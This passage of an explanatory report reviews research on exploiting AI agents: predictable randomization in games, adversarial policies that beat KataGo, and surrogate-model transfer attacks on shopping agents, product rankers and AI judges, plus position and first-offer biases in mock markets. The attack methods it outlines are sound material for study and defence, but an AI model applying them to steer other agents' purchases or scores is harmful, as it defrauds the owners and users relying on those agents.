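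The random-number tool helped only the models that used it with the right odds. Haiku drew a random number for almost every decision, and the opponent's gain disappeared. Gemma used the tool for nearly every decision when k was 2, which ended its habit of picking the first option, but it rarely used the tool when the prize was larger and kept playing Top. Nemotron used the tool but chose the wrong odds. With k at 8, it played Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%, which accounts for most of the opponent's remaining gain.

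The estimates for Haiku and Luna with the tool are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but Foster calculated that an opponent who knew their exact odds for each prompt might still gain as much as 14% from Haiku and 18.5% from Luna. He designed this part of the analysis after reading the replies, which makes it somewhat less convincing than a test planned in advance.

The opponent in these calculations has an advantage over most outsiders because it knows the exact prompt, including the order of the options. A seller facing a firm's buying agent would have to guess the prompt. But the opponent also chooses one action per prompt in advance and never adjusts it, so an opponent that learned during a series of games might do better.

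### Following stated odds

A model can fail at a game like this because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it can't follow the right ones. To separate these causes, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. He used nine probabilities from 1% to 99%.

Models that reasoned first almost always chose the more likely letter. When the odds were unequal, Haiku and Gemini did so in every reply, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found the same pattern in larger models from the previous year. When they asked for a "1" 49% of the time and a "0" otherwise, the models answered "0" nearly every time. All eight models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, switched abruptly from "0" to "1" as the requested share of "1"s passed 50%.

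Yang and Zhang also tested models on an uneven game of matching pennies in which they should have played heads 40% of the time. The models could work out the correct strategy but didn't follow it. The researchers then gave a similar game a business setting, in which a start-up chose between a luxury and an affordable product while a larger rival tried to guess its choice. The models mostly stopped looking for the equilibrium and tried to out-think the rival. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the smaller prize because it reasoned that the rival would expect the start-up to pursue the bigger one. A rival that rented the same model could have reproduced this reasoning and guessed the start-up's choice.

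Showing a model its earlier choices brought its totals closer to the target odds but made its individual choices easier to predict. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row at 50–50 odds with its own record in view. Five of the six models chose each letter about half the time, but they switched letters on 80% to 99% of turns. In ordinary matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would win an average of 60 to 98 cents per dollar staked against these five. All 48 of Gemma's sequences at 50–50 odds contained exactly five of each letter. At odds of one in three, Gemma chose the less likely letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws. An opponent who counts the letters can use such quotas to predict the last few choices in a sequence.

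The random-number tool almost completely solved this part of the problem, cutting the average gap between the stated odds and the models' actual choices from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce. The models used the tool nearly every time in this task, presumably because the instructions mentioned a probability. When the game left them to decide whether to randomize, several chose not to. An owner who knows the right odds can therefore do better by stating them and supplying the tool than by supplying the tool alone.

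### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature makes a model less predictable in one sense. Foster varied the temperature for the three open models when they answered without reasoning. Qwen departed from its usual choice for a prompt in 9% of replies at the lowest temperature and 31% at the highest temperature that still gave reliably valid answers.

But this extra randomness pushes the probability of each choice towards one half, whatever the equilibrium is. That helps the Row player, whose equilibrium probability is one half, and hurts the Column player. With k at 8, Gemma as Column should have played Left 12.5% of the time. It played Left 28.1% of the time at the lowest temperature and 31.7% at the highest. The higher temperature made Gemma easier to exploit. With a base prize of $10, a Row player who always chose Top would have earned an average of about $29.70 a game at the lowest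 temperature and $32.20 at the highest.

Raising the temperature may add even less randomness to the choices of a model that reasons first. Yang and Zhang raised it to the maximum for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model still gave the more likely answer almost every time, probably because different lines of reasoning lead to the same conclusion, which makes the answer almost certain. Temperature can't be raised much further either, since at a setting of 2 about 13% of Gemma's replies in Foster's game were invalid.

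### Playing many rounds

Over many rounds, an opponent can look for patterns in both the frequency and the order of a model's moves. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), a study of models playing rock-paper-scissors, sorts each move by whether the player repeated the previous move, switched to the one that beats it, or switched to the one that loses to it. An opponent who tracks any of these habits can use it to win more often.

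In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older open models play 50 rounds of matching pennies with access to the full history. The three larger models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, chose heads and tails about equally often, but they did so by alternating, a pattern that counting heads and tails alone would miss. At temperature zero, two copies of the same model alternated in step. With Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the copy whose goal was to match won all 50 rounds. The other copy kept alternating even though the history showed that it had lost every round. These models answered without reasoning, which may have made the pattern harder for them to detect.

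Some habits depend on the wording of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the three larger models, answering without reasoning, cooperated in every round against copies of themselves. When the actions were called "Circle" and "Square" instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the game was described neutrally, the models mixed the two actions erratically. An opponent who had learned the habit under one description would have been wrong under the other. The habit was also hard to exploit for long, because the larger models soon defected against a smaller model that defected.

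*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested language models at rock, paper, scissors against a program that read the probabilities a model gave to each move before each round and played whatever beat the most likely one. Models that had been trained further to act as assistants did worse than the original text predictors because they put more of their probability on a single move. The program had more information than an ordinary outsider, who couldn't see these probabilities.

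*String Seed of Thought* (2025) tested a language model against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs that relied only on past moves. The programs saw the whole history of each 100-game match, while the model saw none of it. The prompt told the model to write out a random string and derive its move from that. The paper reports that this made the model's play random enough to withstand the programs. Hiding the history probably helped too, because Foster's models alternated and filled quotas when they could see their own record. These studies didn't test whether an adaptive opponent could learn to beat current models that reason and have a random-number tool, and Foster leaves the question open.

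### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

A Go program doesn't need to randomize its moves, because both players see the whole board. If it always made the best move, an opponent who knew its moves in advance would gain no advantage. Predicting the program's moves helps an opponent win only if some of those moves are mistakes.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, had learned by playing millions of games against itself and was far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat it.

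The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position and see its output, but they didn't use its weights. A Go program chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, normally assuming that its opponent plays the way it does. The adversary program instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games, so it became good at beating KataGo but not at Go in general.

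A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary first exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new match.

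Training a new adversary against the repaired program exposed a more serious weakness. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against an unrepaired KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting well above the best human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72%. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

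The adversary that beat KataGo was a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents was therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against one that had studied it. In self-play both sides had the same blind spot, so neither was likely to exploit it. An owner who tests a buying agent only against ordinary sellers could miss a costly weakness for a similar reason.

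The adversarial program did poorly against other engines. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman, because it was still predicting KataGo's moves and these engines often played differently. The idea behind the attack transferred much better. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the trap without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the trap against several leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. An outsider may therefore be able to find a weakness in one program and exploit it in another that they can't study closely.

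### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer win a game against the newest KataGo network if KataGo searched even briefly. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the same trap.

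Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. The second was an arms race, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle nine times. For the third, they built a Go program from scratch around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. In the table, the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move when it faced newly trained adversaries.

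| Defence | Result against old attacks | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on trap positions | No losses to the original adversary | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Lost a few percent of games at most | 42% |
| Different type of network | Lost 2.5% to the original adversary, with much less search | 78% |

All three new adversaries used the ring trap again. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, which hardly matters to a human defender, but the programs didn't generalise from one version to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick against a KataGo network from late 2023. Their adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing. This won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but worked less well against deeper search.

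The defences did make attacks harder. After the arms race, an adversary trained from an early starting point, using less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Training the more successful adversary in the table took 26% of the program's computing power. Protecting a program against a known attack also took relatively little computing power, and within the arms race the researchers used 18 times as much to find attacks as to defend against them. But an attacker who can keep practising against the finished program can adapt after its defences are fixed. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against far more varied attacks, or letting the program go on learning while attackers probe it.

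KataGo's *Extra Networks* page mentions continuing work on blind spots through 2025, and its training site added a new strongest network in March 2026. The site calculates ratings only from games between KataGo networks and doesn't report any matches against freshly trained adversaries. The ratings show that the program has become stronger at ordinary Go, but they don't measure whether it is still weak against adversaries.

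## Do attacks prepared on a substitute model work on the real one?

The program that learned to beat KataGo practised against a copy of it and did poorly against other Go engines. An outsider who wants to mislead a company's AI agent usually has no copy to practise on. They can practise on a substitute model instead and hope that whatever misleads it also misleads the agent.

Suppose a merchant wants shopping agents to choose a particular product. The merchant downloads an open model to use as the surrogate and uses its weights to calculate how small changes to the product's photo would affect its choice. The merchant adjusts the photo until the surrogate picks the product, keeping the changes too small for people to notice, then tests whether the photo makes the target pick it too. Success against the target is called *transfer*. An attack is targeted if it has to cause one particular mistake,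 and untargeted if any mistake counts as success.

The transfer rate depends on which attempts the researchers count. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) defines it as the probability that an input misleads the target, given that it misled the surrogate. If 50 of 100 altered photos mislead the surrogate, and 20 of those 50 mislead the target, the rate is 40% by this definition but 20% if all 100 photos are counted. The 40% matters more to a merchant who can choose from many photos and discard those that fail on the surrogate, while the 20% matters more to one who has to use a particular photo.

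Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed this kind of attack in 2016 and 2017 against classifiers whose workings the attacker couldn't see. They trained the surrogate on the target's answers and used it to generate further queries. *PRADA* (2018) describes a rerun of their method on a handwritten-digit classifier. After about 100,000 queries, attacks prepared on the surrogate made the target misclassify 57% of digits, compared with 7.5% for random changes of the same maximum size. Attacks meant to produce a specific wrong digit succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 1% for random changes. In 2017, Liu and colleagues attacked classifiers of ordinary photographs without knowing what data the targets had been trained on (described in Klause and Bunzel, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, 2025). These results are now mainly of historical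 interest, because the targets were far simpler than the models behind today's agents.

### Why attacks transfer

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2015 that an attack transfers because it changes the input in a direction that closely matches the model's weights. Models trained for the same task might have similar weights, and so be vulnerable to the same change. According to Klause and Bunzel, this explanation came from experiments on small images, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't hold for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

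There is better evidence that attacks transfer when models rely on the same features of an input. Many models that handle both images and text use a ready-made image encoder, which turns each picture into numbers. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports attacks on LLaVA, an open model whose encoder is CLIP-L/14. The attacks succeeded 55.4% of the time when they were prepared on that same encoder, and 19.6% of the time when they were prepared on a very different one, DINOv2-B.

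In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacks to make it harder to mislead. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks prepared on models trained this way did more damage to other models than attacks prepared on ordinary ones. A likely reason is that adversarial training makes a model rely less on its own fragile quirks, so an attack has to alter features that other models use too. However, the most robust substitutes didn't consistently produce attacks that transferred better in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which ranked 68 defended image classifiers by robustness and tested substitutes from across the ranking.

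The effect of shared training data is harder to isolate. *PRADA* notes that an attacker benefits when the surrogate and the target both start from pre-trained models, but models that start from the same pre-trained model share weights as well as data. A clean test would vary the data while keeping the model design the same.

Another explanation concerns the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get another. For a buying agent, the boundary is where offers go from accepted to rejected. An attack pushes an input across the substitute's boundary, and it works on the target if the target's boundary is in nearly the same place. *Army of Thieves* (2023) describes copies of an image classifier that were accurate and agreed well with the original, but only 52% to 60% of attacks transferred when the copies had a different design. The researchers think that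 the copies had learned the right answers but not the same boundaries, though they inferred this from the transfer rates and didn't compare the boundaries directly.

If similarity between models explains transfer, measuring it should predict how well an attack transfers. Klause and Bunzel tested this with 20 image classifiers and 14 versions of various attacks. They scored how similarly the networks represented images internally, then gave those scores and each network's number of layers to a program that predicted transfer rates. For one group of untargeted attacks, its predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rate 74% of the time. But when they combined all the attacks, it did worse than always guessing the average rate. The best substitute was often AlexNet, an old and simple network, and the larger networks were generally the easiest to attack.

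### Agents that shop

In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) tested an attack on AI shopping agents. They made 200 scenarios from Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each showing one cheap and one expensive product, and told the agent to buy the cheaper one. The attack altered only the photo of the expensive product. When they prepared it directly on two open agents, those agents chose the expensive product in about 80% of scenarios, compared with 4% without the attack.

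They then tried altered photos on three commercial models that they had not used to prepare the attack. They prepared one set of photos on a single surrogate, Qwen-VL, and another on Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 together. The table shows how often each commercial model chose the expensive product.

| What the agent saw | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered page | 2% | 2% | 2% |
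| Photo prepared on one surrogate | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Visible "Best Deal" label | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Visible pop-up | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| Photo prepared on two surrogates | 41% | 39% | 35% |

A "Best Deal" label, which requires no surrogate, worked better than the photo prepared on one. The second surrogate roughly tripled the success rate. Qian and Kang attribute the attack's success partly to training data, from which models may learn to associate a product's appearance with its price, but they didn't test this by changing the data. In a small additional test, the success rate fell from 82% on the CLIP encoder to between 39% and 52% on three others, which fits the explanation based on shared features.

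A merchant could profit even if the attack rarely worked, unless the shopping site punishes merchants who try it. If the attack fails, the agent buys the cheaper product, as it would have anyway, so the merchant loses only the cost of preparing the photo. However, the experiment was easier for the attacker than a real sale would be. The attacker knew how the page would look and where the product would appear, and the agent chose between only two products in a single step.

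The targets in that experiment are now old. In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues tested newer models for *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). Using five open models as surrogates, they altered photographs so that a model would describe a different image chosen by the attacker. They tested 1,000 altered photographs on each target, and the attack succeeded on 56% of them against GPT-5.6 Luna, 60% against GPT-5.6 Terra, 61% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 76% against Claude Opus 5 and 81% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. They don't report how often an unaltered photograph would count as a success, but accidental matches must be rare, because the weakest earlier attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time on six slightly older commercial models.

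These rates are much higher than those for shopping, but the models only had to describe a picture in 25 words or fewer. An attack counted as a success if GPT-4o rated the description at least 0.5 for similarity to the model's description of the attacker's image. An agent that misidentifies a product in a photo might still read the correct name and price beside it. The results show that attacks can still change how recent models describe images, but not how often they would change what an agent buys.

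### Rankers, recommenders and judges

Online shops also use language models to decide which products to list first. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to prepare short additions to camera descriptions. They repeated each test ten times with the products in random order. The target product's average rank should be 5.5 if the additions had no effect, and a lower number means it was listed nearer the top.

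On the surrogate, the additions improved the average rank to 3.37. They worked about as well on three other small open models, with average ranks of 3.32, 3.49 and 3.92. On GPT-5.1, the average rank was 5.76, slightly worse than the 5.5 expected if the additions had done nothing. The researchers don't claim that their method works reliably on commercial models, only that it keeps "partial" effectiveness, but this result doesn't support even that weaker claim. Additions from an older method did slightly worse on GPT-5.1, with an average rank of 5.95.

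Recommenders can share a weakness that attackers can find without a substitute model. *Ranked by Position* (2026) changed only the order in which a language model received the items it had to rank. In a test with films, trying up to 50 orders got 12% of unsuitable films into the top five, while a reference system that ignores order put none there. All eight language models in the study had this weakness, and larger models weren't clearly better. But the researchers tried the orders directly on each recommender, so the 12% doesn't measure how often an attack prepared on one model works on another. It also allows for up to 50 attempts, and sellers often can't control the order in which a shop lists products.

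Suppliers might also try to mislead an AI judge that scores their work. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) tested this with 750 images that models graded for quality. The researchers altered the images to get better scores from a substitute model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then showed them to the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B and to GPT-5. With the three sets of grading instructions used for all three models, the attack raised the substitute's scores by 11 to 13 points out of 100, the larger Qwen model's by 4 to 6, and GPT-5's by no more than 0.7.

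The paper calls this "robust cross-architecture transferability". But with the same instructions, random noise raised the scores of a different model, the larger sibling, by 0.2 to 0.8 points, about as much as the attack raised GPT-5's. A supplier would gain almost nothing from such an attack, except perhaps in a near tie.

Attacks on AI judges of text seem to transfer better between open models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports transfer rates of 50.5% to 62.6%, with about 200 trials per model. Attacks succeeded less often against the commercial judges in the same study, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, than against the open ones, but they still worked 25% to 46% of the time, depending on the method.

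### Does a more faithful copy make a better attack?

If a copy is perfect, any attack that works on it also works on the original. Jagielski and colleagues confirmed this with the small networks they had copied almost exactly, where 100% of attacks transferred. With imperfect copies, higher fidelity doesn't reliably make attacks more successful.

Research on agents and judges usually measures only fidelity, as Sun and colleagues did, or only transfer, so it doesn't settle the question. Qian and Kang measured transfer but not how often their surrogates and targets agreed about ordinary purchases. *PRADA* measured both fidelity and transfer, on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. The table shows results after about 100,000 queries. The agreement score weights each digit or type of sign equally, and the last column gives the success rate of targeted attacks.

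| Target | How the copier generated most queries | Agreement with target | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Papernot's method | 95.1% | 10.6% |
| Digits | Steps towards random other digits | 97.9% | 39.3% |
| Traffic signs | Papernot's method | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Traffic signs | Steps towards random other signs | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Traffic signs | Random changes of colour | 62.5% | 27.5% |

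For traffic signs, the substitute that agreed most with the target was the worst for preparing attacks. It was trained on images with random colour changes, which probably helped it learn to recognise signs in different lighting, and this helped with ordinary photographs. Training on images altered step by step from one sign towards another helped a substitute learn more about the boundaries between signs, which an attack has to cross. An outsider who wants to forecast ordinary choices should therefore collect different data from one who wants to cause a mistake.

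The surrogate's design also affected agreement and transfer differently. *PRADA* tested every combination of five network designs for the target and the surrogate. A surrogate more complex than the target usually agreed with it at least as well as one of the same design. But in 19 of the 20 combinations where the designs differed, fewer attacks transferred than when they matched.

Transfer can vary widely even when the surrogate and target, and therefore the fidelity, stay the same. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) compares attacks on models that match images to captions. PGD and Co-Attack each succeeded about 95% of the time on the surrogate, ALBEF. On another model, TCL, PGD succeeded 34% of the time, Co-Attack 65%, and a third attack, DRA, 89%. Co-Attack and DRA had more freedom than PGD because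 they alter the caption as well as the image. But most of the methods that Jia and colleagues compared used the same five surrogates and the same limit on changes to the image, and the average success rates of these methods on six commercial models still ranged from 0.1% to 75%.

### How a faithful surrogate can fail

High fidelity may not be enough when the mistakes an attacker wants to exploit are rare. Suppose a buying agent would make a costly mistake on 100 of 10,000 possible offers, and the seller has a surrogate that agrees with the agent 95% of the time, with its errors spread evenly. The surrogate correctly predicts 95 of the 100 mistakes, but it also predicts 495 mistakes that the agent wouldn't make (5% of the other 9,900 offers). An offer picked at random from these 590 would work only 16% of the time (95/590). At 99% fidelity the figure rises to 50%, and at 99.9% to 91%.

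The seller searches for offers where the surrogate makes a mistake instead of picking ordinary offers, and this search also turns up offers where the surrogate mispredicts the agent. The rarer the agent's real mistakes are, the larger the share of the surrogate's mistakes that the agent would not make.

A second surrogate helps because two surrogates are less likely to both be wrong about an offer than one is alone. If the seller has two surrogates with 95% fidelity and independent errors, both will show about 90 of the agent's real mistakes and 25 that the agent doesn't make, so an offer that misleads both works 78% of the time. Real surrogates often share errors, so the improvement should be smaller, but this may help explain why a second surrogate made such a difference in Qian and Kang's experiment.

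The calculation assumes that a copy reproduces the target's mistakes as reliably as its correct answers. In practice, copies tend to reproduce mistakes less reliably. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) found that copies of image classifiers learned the target's correct answers significantly better than its wrong ones. If the surrogate reproduced only 40 of the agent's 100 mistakes and still showed 495 that the agent doesn't make, its overall fidelity would still be about 94%, but the offer would work only 7% of the time.

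An attack prepared on an accurate substitute can also fail because the real system has different instructions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that changing a judge's prompt template can alter its resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points. A supplier who rents the same model as the judge but writes a different grading prompt could prepare an attack that works in testing and fails on the real judge.

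### How a poor surrogate can succeed

A surrogate that agrees with the agent on only 60% of offers can still produce an attack that works every time, if it shares the mistake the attack exploits. The surrogate's errors on other offers don't matter, because the seller never has to make those offers. Similarly, a language model that recommends very different films from the target could still reveal that the order of the list affects the ranking.

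Weaknesses can come from the task rather than from the details of a model. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared attacks on four AI judges and found that one combination of hand-written manipulations was the most effective attack on all four. Manipulations designed around the way judges evaluate answers worked more reliably across models than isolated changes to the text. Similarly, a person who understood the ring trap in Go could use it against several engines without predicting most of their moves.

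Repeated attempts also make up for a poor surrogate. If each attack has an independent 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will work. But if the attacks all rely on a weakness that the target doesn't have, they aren't independent, and all 20 may fail. An outsider who can try attacks on the target will find this out and can stop using the bad surrogate.

### Why published rates can mislead

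A small set of examples may happen to be easy to attack. Jia and colleagues' method succeeded 85.5% of the time on six commercial models with 100 pairs of images, but 75.0% of the time with 1,000 pairs. The two older methods they tested on both sets also scored about ten percentage points higher on the smaller one, so the 100 pairs must have been easier to attack. The comparison between methods is still fair, but 85.5% is too high an estimate of the danger.

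Researchers can also make an attack look successful by starting the target product in a bad position. Earlier tests of attacks on product rankings always put the target product last in the list given to the model, so it had plenty of room to rise. When Xing and colleagues put the products in random order, one of the older methods left its target products at an average rank of 5.9 to 6.8 on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the type of product. The expected rank with no attack was 5.5, so the method apparently moved its products down the ranking.

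An average across several targets can hide the result for the one that matters. In Xing and colleagues' main transfer test, the attack worked only on the three small open models and not on GPT-5.1, so it would not have threatened a shop that uses GPT-5.1. Yet the average rank across these four models, which excludes the surrogate, was 4.1, which looks like a clear success.

Many studies also test models that few companies still use. The October 2026 study of AI judges used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both released by early 2024. But newer models aren't always harder to attack. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, the strongest older method succeeded more often on GPT-5.5 (45%) than on GPT-5.4 (39%), and more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash (71%) than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (67%). It succeeded only 25% to 32% of the time on the three GPT-5.6 models, but the new method succeeded 56% to 61% of the time on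 them, so the lower rates were partly due to the limits of the older attack.

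## Have people profited from predicting automated buyers and traders?

People have made money by predicting how automated traders would respond to them, but in the best-documented cases those traders were simple rule-based programs. The evidence on agents built on language models comes mainly from mock markets and from small shops run as experiments. The mock markets show how much a seller could gain from an agent's ordinary habits, without doctoring a photo or building a surrogate model.

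### A shelf of eight products

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an online shop to find out what makes an AI agent choose one product over another. Each page showed eight listings taken from Amazon, all for the same kind of product, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent was told to buy whatever would suit a typical person. It had to choose from a screenshot of the page and couldn't open individual product pages. The main tests used three 2025 models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

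The models favoured different products. Claude bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two bought it about 25% of the time. Someone who always predicted that Claude would buy that watch would be right 45% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among eight products.

To find out what drove the choices, the researchers made 500 versions of the shelf for each of eight kinds of product, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard formula in economics for choices among several options. It gives each product a score U, which is the sum of the effects of its row, column, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks a product is eᵁ for that product divided by the sum of eᵁ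 for all eight products on the shelf.

For GPT-4.1, being in the top row adds 1.045 to a product's score and being in the first column adds 1.122. The second column adds 0.019, the third subtracts 0.013, and the bottom row and fourth column add nothing. If the eight products are identical, the bottom-right one scores 0 and the top-left one scores 2.167 (1.045 + 1.122). Raising e to those scores gives 1 and about 8.73, and the results for all eight products add up to about 23.36. GPT-4.1 therefore picks the bottom-right product 4.3% of the time (1/23.36) and the top-left one 37.4% of the time (8.73/23.36).

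The same calculation for all three models gives these extremes:

| Model | Best position | Chance of selection | Worst position | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

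A seller who wants to use this pattern needs to know which model is shopping. A product in the top left corner has a 37% chance of being bought with GPT-4.1 but an 11% chance with Claude, slightly worse than in a random position. The seller doesn't have to predict individual purchases. A forecast that GPT-4.1 will buy the top-left product is usually wrong, but over thousands of purchases that position still brings in three times as many sales as an average one.

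The fitted formula also converts a product's position into an equivalent price change. Raising the price lowers the product's score by the price weight times the logarithm of the new price divided by the old. For GPT-4.1, the price weight is 1.612 and moving from the bottom row to the top adds 1.045 to the score, so the move offsets a price increase of 91% (e^(1.045/1.612) = 1.91). The same move offsets an increase of 113% with Claude but only 17% with Gemini. The larger figures are probably extrapolations, because the researchers kept their price changes small enough not to transform the market.

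Sellers usually can't choose their position, but many shops sell good positions as advertising. The "Sponsored" label itself lowered a product's 10% chance of being selected by an agent to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. With GPT-4.1 and Claude, the gain from a better row is several times larger than that loss. The shop's own "Overall Pick" label had a much larger effect, raising a 10% chance to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini.

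An agent's owner loses money when these habits outweigh price or quality. In a simpler test, the researchers offered otherwise identical products, one of them slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it 29% of the time. Bigger differences led to fewer mistakes.

A seller's knowledge of these habits can suddenly become outdated. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row, and sales moved between products even though nothing in the shop had changed. A seller who had paid for a place in the bottom row would have gone from an advantage to a disadvantage.

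The habits also depend on how the shop presents its products. When the agents received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a screenshot, position still affected their choices, but Claude now preferred the first item. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference with either format.

### Rewriting the description

Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller could do without help from the shop. They had each model shop 200 times in each category and recorded what it bought. They then picked one product and used another language model to act for its seller. They gave the seller's model the page, the product's features and every product's share of sales, and told it to rewrite the product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. They put the new description on the page and repeated the 200 trials with the products in the same positions.

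Products with rewritten descriptions gained an average of 2.7 percentage points in share of sales with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most of the rewrites had no clear effect, but six of the 24 combinations of product and model showed a statistically significant gain of 9 to 24 points. The biggest of many noisy results tend to be overestimates, so a seller who reused one of the successful descriptions would probably gain somewhat less.

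Even so, a seller needs very little accuracy to break even, because a rewrite costs almost nothing and a seller who can see the sales figures can restore the old description if the new one does worse. But the experiment changed only one seller's description at a time, and if every seller rewrote theirs, the gains might cancel out. The experiment also didn't test whether buyers ended up with worse products, and a clearer description could help an agent choose well.

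*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated what might happen if shops and sellers both adapted. One shop and six sellers learned by trial and error alone over 20,000 rounds. The buying agent was a formula with biases based on earlier measurements, including those of Allouah and colleagues. Consumers' gains, measured as product quality minus price, fell by 27% when only the shop learned and by 37% when the sellers learned too. When only the sellers learned, consumers' gains rose by about 10%, because the better sellers could afford more promotion and the shop still ranked products by quality.

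The simulation shows that an agent's owner can lose money even if nobody sets out to exploit the agent. The simulation's percentages are less informative, because they depend on biases that Affonso fixed in advance. A real shop would have to relearn the agent's habits whenever an update changed them, as one did with Gemini.

### The first offer wins

Outsiders can use another habit of agents that negotiate with several businesses. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, AI agents buy meals and building work for customers from other AI agents that represent businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. It is instructed to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

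All the models tended to accept whichever of three proposals arrived first, and they rarely chose the third. The tendency was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, and even then the model took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time.

A business can predict this without transcripts or a surrogate, and it needs only a fast server to take advantage. The researchers point out that companies might then compete on speed instead of on price or quality. The test recorded which proposal the agent accepted but not how much extra the first business to respond could have charged, so it doesn't show how much that business could gain. If the agents take any offer that meets their requirements, as the researchers suspect, the first business could probably charge more than if the agents compared offers.

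Position in a list mattered much less here than in the mock shop. With three identical businesses in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. GPT-4.1 had strongly favoured the top left corner in the mock shop, so a seller can't assume that a preference measured in one market will appear in another. The small open model Qwen3-4B, however, strongly favoured the business listed third, choosing it 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

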